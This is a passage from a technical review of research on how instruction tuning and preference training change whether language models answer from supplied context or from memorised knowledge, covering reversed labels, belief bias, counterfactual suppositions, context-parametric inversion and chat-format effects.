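The mix of facts and the size of the models don't seem to explain the difference. On athletes' sports, which dominate the data of Pandere and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered from memory only 1.1 points more often after post-training, and the smallest Ministral-3 Instruct did so 5.1 points more often. These changes are small compared with drops of more than 40 points in context reliance in models of about the same size.

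Both papers gave every model plain text to continue, without the chat format, the special markers that normally show a post-trained model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. This keeps the input identical for base and post-trained models, and Fouilhé and colleagues reasonably point out that adding markers for only some models would mix the effect of training with the effect of wording. However, it also means that both papers tested post-trained models outside their normal setting, which may matter more for some model families than for others. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that most of the instruction-tuned models they tested retrieved information from the prompt less well with the chat format than without it, so plain text may understate the change that users would see.

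Differences in scoring probably explain less, since both papers searched only the first ten tokens of the reply. Fouilhé and colleagues reported memory answers as a share of all replies, which can fall because a model gives more replies of other kinds. That can't explain the large rise in context answers from Qwen3-8B. Most likely, the developer's training recipe usually determines the direction of the change, and the wording strongly affects its size.

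### Which stage of training is responsible

Pandere and colleagues attribute the shift to instruction tuning, but their comparison can't separate its effect from that of later training. Before releasing these models, Meta, Alibaba and Google gave them supervised training on example responses, then further training on preferences or other rewards. The difference between a base model and the released assistant reflects the combined effect of all these stages. If instruction tuning lowered context reliance by 0.50 and preference training then raised it by 0.10, the comparison would show only the net drop of 0.40.

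This matters because Yamin and colleagues attribute the drop to feedback in particular. If the example responses caused all of it, raters' preferences between answers did not contribute. These comparisons don't reveal the mechanism, and researchers' guesses about it conflict. Hagström and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models more critical of unreliable information. Du and colleagues suggest that it makes models attend more strongly to instructions and examples in the prompt, which would seem to produce more context answers, not fewer.

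A better test would use models with a public checkpoint after each training stage. Yang and colleagues used three such models in their study of sycophancy, and running the terse prompts on the same checkpoints would take little computing time.

### When the memory answer is better

A fall in context reliance is not necessarily a fault. The prompt about Afghanistan contains no instruction to pretend that the official language is French. If a user had made a mistake, or an attacker had planted the sentence in a web page, "Persian" would be the better answer. Pandere and colleagues therefore regard the shift as useful resistance to short false insertions, though one that a fluent lie can still overcome.

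The same resistance could be harmful when a short statement is true and the model's memory is out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the 2026 World Cup final, in which Spain defeated Argentina, the champions since 2022. A model trained before the final should accept a one-line note about the result. Neither paper tests this, because all the statements in their conflict prompts are false. A model that rejects only implausible claims would therefore get the same score as one that distrusts all short statements. Adding true statements about events after the model's training data ends would distinguish the two.

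These experiments also do not show what happens when the user explicitly asks the model to suppose something. Suppositions were among the phrasings that models followed most in the benchmark by Du and colleagues, but their comparison of base and post-trained models groups suppositions with six other sentence forms. Hagström and colleagues offer a further hint that post-trained models can follow a falsehood when the task is clearer. The models that had not already scored nearly perfectly on single false sentences all did so with a better-chosen prompt. But they only had to repeat the false answer, which is much easier than working out what else would follow from it.

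## Reasoning from a premise or rule known to be false

A model can repeat a false fact by copying it, but to draw a conclusion from it, the model must combine it with a rule or another fact. At each step it can revert to what it learned in pretraining, so a model that copies perfectly might still fail the causal questions of Yamin and colleagues. Conversely, a model that does not accept a bare claim about Afghanistan's official language may reason well from it once the user writes "suppose".

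Much of the evidence on how training affects this harder task comes from tasks similar to the Paris question, such as using labels with reversed meanings and judging logical arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

### Reversed labels

A language model can learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The prompt might show 32 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and end with a new review for the model to label. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2023) reversed the labels in such prompts, so that the examples contradicted what the model already knew. Every bad review was now labelled "positive", and a model that learns from these examples has to label a new good review "negative".

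The researchers still scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score 0%, one that ignored them would keep its usual accuracy, and one that guessed at random would score 50%. If every answer is one of the two labels, context reliance is 1 minus accuracy.

"Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently" compared three sizes of Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning on about 1,800 language tasks. When every label in the examples was reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, a context reliance of 0.69. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below 50% at any size, so it followed the reversed labels no more often than chance.

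To check whether instruction tuning had just made the models worse at learning from examples, the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no prior meaning. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on this test. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 points and almost caught up with a PaLM model nearly eight times its size. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both models' ability to learn new labels and their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings, but strengthens the reliance more. They didn't measure the two effects on a common scale, so this comparison is based on which one prevailed when they conflicted.

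This comparison supports part of Yamin and colleagues' claim, since the same models relied more on prior knowledge after post-training. But Flan-PaLM learned from example answers and no rater scored its responses, so feedback can't have caused the change.

In one contrary result, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which the researchers list as an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when they reversed all the labels. It followed the reversed labels more often than any PaLM model did, whereas the original GPT-3 models followed them no more often than chance. The researchers left these models out of their before-and-after comparison because they couldn't establish that instruction tuning was the only difference between them. It is also uncertain which model the result belongs to, because Wei and Zhou (2023), in a summary for Google's website under the same title, attribute the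 drop to OpenAI's Codex model code-davinci-002.

### Restoring the ability with arbitrary symbols

Ordinary instruction data gives a model little need to use the examples in a prompt, because the instruction and the label words already define the task. To change this, Wei, Hou and colleagues at Google (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets with the instructions removed and each label replaced by an arbitrary symbol, such as "Foo" or a number. The model could answer correctly only by working out from the examples what each symbol meant. None of the training data contained reversed labels.

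In the test with reversed labels, the answer key was reversed too, so a high score means the model followed the examples. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM had scored far below 50%. The symbol-tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM.

The average was still not significantly better than guessing, although the models did much better on some tasks. The larger models' accuracy with ordinary labels rose by 0.8 to 4.2 points, so they don't seem to have reached 50% by forgetting what "positive" means without learning the reversed meaning. The smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels fell by 6 to 7 points, and Wei and colleagues suggest that symbol tuning may have overridden some of its prior knowledge.

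One kind of supervised training removed much of the models' ability to follow reversed labels, and a fairly short round of another kind restored it. The effect seems to depend more on what the training examples require of the model than on whether developers call the stage instruction tuning. This fits the explanation of Goyal and colleagues, who blame examples in which the prompt only repeats what the model already knows.

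### Reversed labels in newer models

PaLM dates from 2022, and its size and training data are a poor guide to current assistants. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversed-label test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. His main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task, and he concludes from this that small models cannot learn reversed meanings.

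The rate is zero by definition because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, and no answer can match both. Even a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score zero.

The appendix is more useful because it gives separate results for the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table covers the five two-label tasks, with eight examples in each prompt. The share of answers that followed the reversed labels is 100% minus the published accuracy.

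| Task | Followed reversed labels, base | Followed reversed labels, post-trained | Accuracy with correct labels, base | Accuracy with correct labels, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 62.6% | 52.6% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 58.9% | 51.6% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 39.9% | 28.4% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 65.4% | 46.3% | 75.2% | 66.8% |
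| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 45.6% | 55.3% | 71.1% | 64.6% |

On sentiment and duplicate questions, the two versions were about equally accurate with correct labels, but the post-trained version followed reversed labels 7 to 12 points less often. This agrees with the PaLM result. The results on hate speech and paraphrases are harder to interpret because the post-trained version was also less accurate with correct labels.

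The wording of the prompts may explain some of the gap. Each prompt opens with an instruction, such as to classify a review's sentiment as positive or negative, which the reversed examples then contradict. It is reasonable for a model with more training in following instructions to keep classifying reviews normally. The prompt also doesn't state that the words have changed their meaning, so the model could treat the examples as mistakes.

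Eight examples may also be too few. On SST-2, the base model followed the reversed labels 21.5% of the time after one example, 33.6% after four and 62.6% after eight. Because the rate rose so steeply, it seems premature to conclude that models of this size can't follow reversed labels.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Logic problems avoid some of this ambiguity, because they state their premises outright and ask only what follows. Consider this syllogism:

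1. Everything in Paris is in Italy.
2. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
3. Therefore, the Eiffel Tower is in Italy.

The premises are that everything in Paris is in Italy and that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so it follows that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy. The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are, even though the first premise and the conclusion are false in the real world. The premises also give the tower's location, so the model has to let them override what it learned in training (contextual override) but does not have to recall any facts from training (selective retrieval).

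Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Someone with this bias would call the Paris argument invalid. They might also accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true: "Everything in Paris is in France. The Eiffel Tower is in France. Therefore, the Eiffel Tower is in Paris." This argument is invalid because, by the same reasoning, every building in Lyon would be in Paris.

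*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in base and post-trained models. It used 672 arguments about real things and 672 about invented ones, as in "All zint are thade", where no conclusion is more believable than another. One score is the accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions minus the accuracy on valid arguments about invented things. The other is the accuracy on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions minus the accuracy on invalid arguments about invented things. A score of 0 means no bias.

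| Model | Training after pretraining | Score on valid arguments | Score on invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.26 | 0.31 |

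The base models show almost no bias, but all the post-trained models show some. Most of the increase was already present after instruction tuning. DaVinci-003, the version with RLHF, scored only 0.02 and 0.10 higher than DaVinci-002. If these scores measure reliance on stored beliefs, training on example responses increased that reliance much more than training on feedback did, though OpenAI has not published exactly how the DaVinci versions differ.

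However, both scores use only arguments where belief and logic support the same answer, so they exclude valid but unbelievable arguments like the Paris syllogism. They show that real-world knowledge helped the post-trained models when it agreed with the logic. The models probably also relied on belief in some cases where it conflicted with the logic, but the scores don't measure how much this lowered their accuracy.

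A bias score near zero can also mean that a model can't do the task at all. A base model that labeled every argument valid would be right about all the valid arguments and wrong about all the invalid ones, whatever their content, so its bias scores on both groups would be zero. Itzhak and colleagues found that accuracy and bias rose together across the three DaVinci models, which suggests that part of the apparent increase in bias came from the models becoming able to do the task. But GPT-4 judged 84% of the arguments correctly and still had a bias score of 0.49 on the invalid ones.

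### Whether the bias comes from pretraining

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), three of the four researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, later looked for the source of such biases. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data, so the researchers concluded that pretraining is the main cause.

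This explains why tuned models differ from one another, but not what tuning changes in each of them. Before instruction tuning, both base models had belief scores between −0.03 and 0.04. After each was tuned on its own data, T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments and 0.39 on invalid ones, while OLMo scored −0.32 and 0.53. Pretraining may have determined the pattern, but it became visible only after instruction tuning. The researchers allow for this by distinguishing the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the bias that appears in its answers.

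When arguments concerned real things instead of invented ones, OLMo accepted fewer valid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected more invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Both changes would also occur if OLMo were simply more likely to answer "invalid" whenever an argument concerned real things, so its scores may not reflect belief at all.

It is also unclear how far the general conclusion applies to belief bias, because only one of the 32 measures concerns it. Most of the others test different habits, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. The experiment included no preference training. Still, it suggests an alternative to Yamin and colleagues' account. A model may come to rely on stored beliefs during pretraining, and learning to answer questions may then reveal that reliance.

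### Explicit suppositions

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tested models with suppositions that nobody could mistake for claims about the real world. One text begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and the test was whether a model gave "cabbages" or "fish" the higher probability. Neither word appears in the text, so the model can't succeed by copying.

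In a second version, the next sentence returns to the real world: "In reality, families feed cats with". Here "fish" is the better word, even though "vegetarians" appears a few words earlier. The table gives the percentage of items for which each model preferred the counterfactual word, over 10,720 texts generated from templates.

| Model | No supposition | After the supposition | After the supposition and "In reality" |
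|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 35.2% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 47.2% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 36.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 14.7% | 71.3% | 28.0% |

GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet are small models with no post-training, so they give a rough baseline. The supposition made three of them prefer "cabbages" more often, but "In reality" did little to reverse this preference. They seem to have relied mostly on the association between vegetarians and cabbages. A base model can thus appear to follow a counterfactual premise without distinguishing what is supposed from what is real. If its score fell after post-training, it might have stopped relying on such associations rather than lost an ability to reason.

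The one exception is GPT-3, which followed the supposition most often and also dropped it when the text returned to reality. The paper describes all five models as pretrained, but its GPT-3 is text-davinci-003, which Itzhak and colleagues class as a model with instruction tuning and RLHF. The only post-trained model in the test therefore did best with explicit suppositions. This doesn't show that post-training helped, because the researchers used the smallest versions of the other models. GPT-3's advantage also shrank on a smaller set of texts from psychology experiments, where "In reality" lowered its preference for the counterfactual word only from 68.8% to 56.2%. Still, its result doesn't fit well with the idea that feedback generally makes models unwilling to follow a supposition.

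The researchers also report that models followed a supposition more strongly when they had stronger knowledge of the fact it contradicted. If so, strong memories alone would not prevent a model from reasoning against them. However, the paper describes both strengths as the difference between the same two log-probabilities, measured with the supposition in one case and without it in the other. A correlation between them could mean only that a model that already favoured "cabbages" without the supposition continued to favour it with the supposition.

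### Mathematics with invented rules

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (October 2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning could apply an invented rule to a mathematics problem. The training rewarded correct final answers and used no human preferences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote ordinary problems by replacing a real rule with a false one, which was stated in the new problem.

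One problem changes the order of operations so that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, then asks for the value of (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2), which the worked solution evaluates at *x* = 0. Under this rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, and got −2/−2 = 1. The problem resembles the Paris question in structure, since the model has to replace one rule and keep the rest of its arithmetic.

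The 3-billion-parameter model solved 64.2% of the ordinary problems but only 36.0% of those with invented rules. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite memorised rules instead of reasoning. The worked examples fit that conclusion, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers matched what the ordinary rule would give. An unfamiliar rule also makes a calculation harder, so some errors could be mistakes in applying the invented rule.

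The quality of the problems is a smaller concern. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of them and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. The answer key can still be doubtful. For example, one problem redefines average speed as time divided by distance and describes a car that covers 120 kilometres in two hours. The key gives 1/60 km/h, but the unit should be hours per kilometre. A model could reasonably object to the key's units, although answering 60 km/h would ignore the rule.

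The test can't show what reinforcement learning changed, because the researchers scored only models that had already gone through it. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and did not report how those models, or their base models, handled the invented rules. The weakness could have been just as large before reinforcement learning, or larger. The training plausibly made it worse, since ordinary mathematics problems never reward a model for setting aside a rule it has learned, but establishing this would require a comparison with the starting models.

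Chen and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting versions on ordinary problems that differed in content from the training set. After training on a narrow set of problems, the smaller model scored 3.75 points lower on the least similar problems, and the larger model scored 2.5 points lower. That group had only 80 problems, so these differences amount to three and two problems, respectively.

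## Instruction-tuning experiments that track use of the prompt

Goyal and colleagues tested models every 50 steps during instruction tuning and found that the models' use of the prompt rose steeply and then fell. Comparing only a base model with a finished assistant would not show this pattern. Nobody rated the models' answers during this training, so raters' preferences can't have caused the fall directly.

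### Rise and fall during training

The researchers used three base models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) and three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Training lasted up to two epochs, or passes through the data. To save computing time, most runs trained only a small set of added weights, but training all the weights of Llama2-7B on TULU gave the same pattern.

They built two tests of knowledge conflict and borrowed a third from an existing benchmark.

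| Test | Prompt | Context answer | Memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | A life of Leonardo da Vinci with Enrico Fermi's name in place of his, then a question about who made the *Mona Lisa* | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| World facts | A passage in which an earthquake in 2030 destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves to Herat, then a question about the capital | Herat | Kabul |
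| Quotes | An instruction to end a quote with the word "heavy", then "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |

The biographies cover 500 real people. The world-facts test has 400 questions about passages that ChatGPT wrote. The position of the answer varies between passages, because many passages in an earlier dataset had the answer near the beginning.

As Llama2-7B trained on TULU, the share of its outputs containing the context answer rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. On the world-facts test alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks (mathematics, general knowledge, science questions and reading comprehension) kept rising long after the decline began. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion. They found it across the three datasets and all three model families, and telling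 the model to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent it.

The quotes test is the closest of the three to an explicit supposition. Rejecting a passage that claims Fermi painted the *Mona Lisa* could be reasonable because the claim is false, but a request to end a phrase with "heavy" makes no false claim. Llama2-7B's score on this test still rose from 40% to 70% and then declined, so resistance to misinformation can't be the whole explanation for the fall.

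Llama2-7B still ended slightly above its starting point, at 35% compared with 30%, so a study that tested only the base and final models would have reported a small gain. The experiment shows that further training can undo most of an early improvement, but it does not show that instruction tuning makes models worse than their base versions at using the prompt.

Some of the early improvement may also have little to do with knowledge conflicts. The researchers put every question into the training dataset's instruction format, and a base model that has never seen this format may not answer at all. The main figures are shares of all outputs, so they would rise as the model learned to answer, even if it relied on context and memory in the same proportions as before.

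The rise and fall might explain some of the disagreement between earlier comparisons of base and post-trained models. Two developers could use similar data but stop training at different points, so that one releases a model near its peak and the other releases one well past it. Developers who use standard benchmarks to decide when to stop would tend to miss the peak. Even the reading-comprehension benchmark, SQuAD, doesn't reveal the decline, because its passages are true and a model can often answer correctly from either the passage or memory.

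The fall also appeared with fluent supporting passages, whereas Pandere and colleagues found little difference between most base and post-trained models with such passages. Some passages in the world-facts test are unclear, though. One states that the Gulf War is widely recognised to have begun with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, then claims that Iraq had actually invaded Qatar. A model that answers "Kuwait" could have taken the word from the passage. Problems like this affect the absolute scores more than the trend, since the researchers used the same questions throughout training.

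### Ruling out simpler explanations

Overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on anything new, probably does not explain why Llama2-7B's score on the quotes test peaked and then dropped. The peak came well before the end of the first epoch, when the model had not yet seen the whole dataset once, and its benchmark scores were still improving.

Ordinary forgetting doesn't fit well either, because performance would usually decline from the start, and here it first improved a great deal.

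Another possibility is that the model learns facts from the training data that contradict the test passages. If Alpaca contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", training on it could make the model less likely to answer "Lyon" when a passage names Lyon as the capital. Goyal and colleagues checked this by removing every example that mentions a country or capital, about 5% of Alpaca, before training. Performance on a separate test about capitals still rose and then fell, so the model had become more inclined to answer from memory even about facts absent from the training data.

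The researchers also considered whether instruction datasets contain too many questions without supporting text, which might teach a model to rely on recall. Most Alpaca examples have no such text. They trained Llama2-7B on only the 30% or so of Alpaca that includes a text or other input, but its use of the prompt still fell. The same happened when they trained on SQuAD, where every answer appears word for word in the passage.

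The SQuAD result is surprising because training a model to find answers in passages should make it better at doing so. To explain the result, Goyal and colleagues checked whether the model needed the passage to answer correctly.

### Emmy, Einstein and the examples that don't need their text

Suppose a training example pairs the text "Emmy loved playing violin in free time" with a question about which instrument Emmy played. The model has no stored facts about Emmy, so it has to use the text. Goyal and colleagues call this a context-critical example. If the name is Einstein instead, the text still contains the answer, but the model may also have it stored and could then answer correctly without using the text.

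The researchers measure the difference by removing the text and calculating the model's perplexity on the correct answer. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability, so "violin" should have high perplexity for Emmy and low perplexity for Einstein.

The earlier words of an example response can also make the text unnecessary for predicting the later ones. During instruction tuning, the model predicts each word of the response while seeing the correct words before it. Suppose the text names a country and the instruction asks for that country's five highest-scoring footballers. The model needs the text to predict the first player. That player's name then reveals the country, so the model can supply the other four from memory.

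To test whether these examples caused the fall, the researchers removed the 25% of examples whose perplexity was lowest when the text was missing. Use of the prompt then barely fell during training with Alpaca and did not fall at all with SQuAD.

This is the most persuasive experiment in the paper because a selective cut to the data removed the effect. A run with a random quarter of the data removed would have made it stronger still, since any cut changes the size and mix of a dataset. But size alone is unlikely to explain the result, because a larger cut that left only the examples with text did not prevent the fall.

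The model scored lower on benchmarks when trained on the filtered data than when trained on the full Alpaca dataset, so examples that a model can answer from memory are evidently useful for other purposes.

### Why the direction changes during training

The proposed explanation is that examples like the Einstein one reduce use of the text only later in training. The gradient, which determines how each step changes the model's weights, is larger for examples the model gets wrong. Early in training, the model does badly on the Emmy example and well on the Einstein one, so most of the correction comes from the Emmy example and pushes the model towards using the text. Once the model can use the text, the Emmy example produces only small corrections. The Einstein example then matters more, and the model can still improve on it by drawing more on memory.

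Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input has up to three tokens: a context, a subject and a relation, as in "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The correct answer is always the context token when there is one. The proof also relies on these assumptions:

- The model starts by paying equal attention to the context and the subject, and none to the relation.
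- Training changes only the weights that control attention.
- At least as many examples need the context as don't.
- For a memorised fact, the subject supports the answer more strongly than the context does.
- Each fact occurs only once in the data, and the token representations have a simple, symmetrical structure.

Under these assumptions, there is a learning rate at which the first training step increases attention to the context and the second reduces it. Given a conflicting prompt, the model's context reliance, calculated from the probabilities of the two answers, rises at the first step and falls at the second.

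A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the reversal can happen. Let *a* be the share of attention on the text, with the rest on the person's name. If the text gives the correct answer a support of *t* and the name gives it a support of *n*, the answer's score is

*z* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*n*

Suppose there are nine wrong answers, each with a score of 0. The probability of the correct answer is then *p* = e^*z* / (e^*z* + 9). Leaving out a factor that is the same for both examples, the push that an example gives towards the text is

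(1 − *p*)(*t* − *n*)

The first part is the model's remaining error. The second part is positive if the text is more useful than the name and negative if it is less so. Let *t* = 4 for both examples, *n* = 0 for Emmy and *n* = 10 for Einstein.

| Attention on the text | Push from the Emmy example | Push from the Einstein example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.20 | −0.05 | +2.15 |
| 80% | +1.07 | −0.28 | +0.79 |
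| 99% | +0.59 | −0.81 | −0.22 |

When attention is split evenly between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge, the model already assigns a probability of over 99% to Einstein having played the violin, so that example has almost no influence. When 99% of the attention is on the prompt, the model has largely stopped using its stored knowledge about Einstein, and the example moves it back toward using that knowledge.

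The calculation also shows a limit of the theory, since attention to the text drops only if a training step overshoots the point where the two pushes balance. That point is at about 95% of attention on the text, and training in very small steps would approach it and stay there. The theorem has a similar limitation, because its proof chooses a learning rate large enough to produce the reversal. By the proof's formulas, the required rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, whereas ordinary training takes many small steps.

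The same numbers also produce too small a fall in context reliance. For a false text that says Einstein loved playing the trumpet, context reliance would be about 5% at even attention, 98% at the overshoot and 96% once the pushes balanced. Llama2-7B lost far more than two points. The theorem gives the direction of each step but doesn't estimate how far context reliance will drop, so the filtering experiment is much better evidence about real models than the proof is.

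Attention in Llama2-7B rose and fell in a similar way during training on Alpaca. The researchers rightly don't draw a causal conclusion from this, because information from the text spreads to other tokens in a network with many layers. Attention to the text's own tokens therefore no longer measures how much the model uses the text.

They also proved two smaller results. Adding memorised questions without any text increases the push towards the subject, which suggests that recall-only examples worsen the fall, though they aren't necessary for it. And if training can change the weights that store facts, the model starts to memorise the answers to examples like the Emmy one and can then answer without their text. This memorisation could contribute to the fall during a second epoch, but it is less likely to explain a peak in the first, before the model has seen any example twice.

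### Remedies and their costs

Filtering requires datasets that keep the question separate from the supplied text, and many do not. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried adding examples in which the text contradicts what the model has memorized. The model can't answer these correctly from memory, so adding them should counteract examples like the Einstein one.

When the added examples equalled 10% of Alpaca, performance on the biographies test improved noticeably. These biographies resemble the added examples, since both replace one name with another. Performance on the quotes test did not improve, and SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. When the added examples equalled only 1% of TULU, SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but the biographies score barely improved.

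The model seems to have learned to accept one kind of counterfactual premise, swapped names in a passage, without getting better at following other instructions that conflict with memory. Wei and colleagues' symbol tuning had a broader effect, which extended to reversed labels, but reversed labels resemble its training task much more than writing an ending for a quote resembles accepting a swapped name.

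Another remedy was to train only the query and key weights, which determine which tokens the model attends to. This should stop the model from storing new facts. It helped on the world-facts test but not on the biographies or quotes, and it could reduce benchmark scores.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites the results of Goyal and colleagues as a reason to add contradictory examples to the training of models that answer from retrieved documents. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that training focused too heavily on supplied texts made Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, more faithful to its context but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers accounted for only part of the drop, since scores also fell considerably among responses of similar length.

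### The effect of the chat format

Training examples also teach a model what to do with text in different parts of a conversation. Wang and colleagues studied this with a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (here, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park) in a long irrelevant text and asks about it. They ran 400 tests on each model, combining 20 text lengths with 20 positions for the sentence, and measured how many of the sentence's key words appeared in the answer.

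One study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models from five families. In most cases, the tuned version recalled less than the base version when the prompt used the chat format. The same tuned model recalled more without the format's markers, sometimes more than its base version.

Most of the losses were small. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the chat format and 95.8% without it, while the 7-billion-parameter version recalled 99.2% and 99.8%. The largest drop in any model was from 99.3% to 84.7%. Removing a few markers restores most of the performance, so the models can still find the sentence after instruction tuning.

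In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a small set of directions in a fine-tuned model's internal activity that controls whether the model answers from context or prior knowledge when the two conflict. Adjusting activity along the same directions also controlled this choice in the base and instruction-tuned versions from that model family. Like Pandere and colleagues' analysis of attention heads, this suggests that post-training mostly changes how a model uses a mechanism it already has.

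To see what the chat format changed, Wang and colleagues measured attention just before each model produced its answer. They used a single attention head from a middle layer, choosing the one that attended most to the user's text. Adding the chat markers reduced this head's attention to the user's text and increased its attention to the assistant's own words. The shift also appeared in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 at text lengths where both models answered perfectly, so it doesn't necessarily cause mistakes.

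They then multiplied attention to everything except the user's text by a factor α between 0 and 1, and rescaled the total to 1. For example, if 60% of attention is on the user's text and α is 0.5, the new share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, a little under half of the gain from removing the chat format. Scores fell slightly on DROP, where the model must calculate with information from a passage. The gain in recall may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best α for each model on the needle test itself.

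These results fit the idea that instruction tuning teaches models to give less weight to what users supply, but the test measures retrieval and contains no knowledge conflict. When a model fails to mention the sandwich, it has missed a sentence, and nothing suggests that it preferred a stored fact. Attending to the assistant's own words is also different from relying on parametric knowledge. Some of the models, including Llama-2-Chat, had also gone through preference training, as in the earlier comparisons of released models.

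### Marking the examples that depend on the user's text

In the second half of the study, Wang and colleagues used the attention of TinyLlama, a small tuned model, to estimate how much each response in an instruction dataset depended on the user's input. At their chosen threshold, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. They attribute the loss of context awareness to the many examples whose responses hardly depend on the user's input. This explanation is close to the one based on Einstein and his violin.

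They kept those examples and added a special token to the context-dependent ones. They then trained three base models on each dataset and put the same token in every test prompt. Reading-comprehension scores on SQuAD were 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than with ordinary instruction tuning in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Results on the needle test varied more. For Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, recall rose from 34% to 70%, but the model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. With WizardLM, which has a larger share of context-dependent instructions, recall rose from 74% to 93% and the conversation rating also improved. With UltraChat, recall fell slightly from 98.5%.

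The researchers acknowledge that the token may also signal other features of the examples it marks, such as their style. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to focus on the prompt when the prompt contains a cue to do so. "Suppose that" could serve as such a cue in ordinary language, but only if the training data contained enough suppositions whose example responses follow the premise.

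### The same instructions with and without supporting text

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, varied whether the training examples included a supporting text. They trained two versions of each base model on about 29,000 examples from an existing dataset. One version was trained on an instruction, a relevant text and the response, and the other on the same examples without the text. All other training settings were the same.

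The researchers then tested both versions with supporting text in the prompt. One of the 11 datasets, NQ Conflict, contains texts that contradict what the models are likely to know.

| Base model | Conflicting texts: trained without text | Conflicting texts: trained with text | Average of 11 datasets: trained without text | Average of 11 datasets: trained with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
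| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 66.5 |

Training with supplied text raised the score on conflicting questions by 11.6 points for Llama 3.1 and by more for the other two models. Across all the datasets, it gave the higher score in 28 of 33 comparisons. One exception was HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts, where Qwen 2.5's score fell from 60.0 to 54.2. So training a model to use supplied text doesn't always help with harder questions.

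The Llama 3.1 version trained with text attended most to the supporting text for 60.6% of the tokens it generated, compared with 23.6% for the version trained without it. Lee and colleagues also compared each version's internal activity with and without a text in the prompt. The similarity averaged 0.55 for the version trained with text and 0.83 for the other, where 1 would mean that adding the text made no difference.

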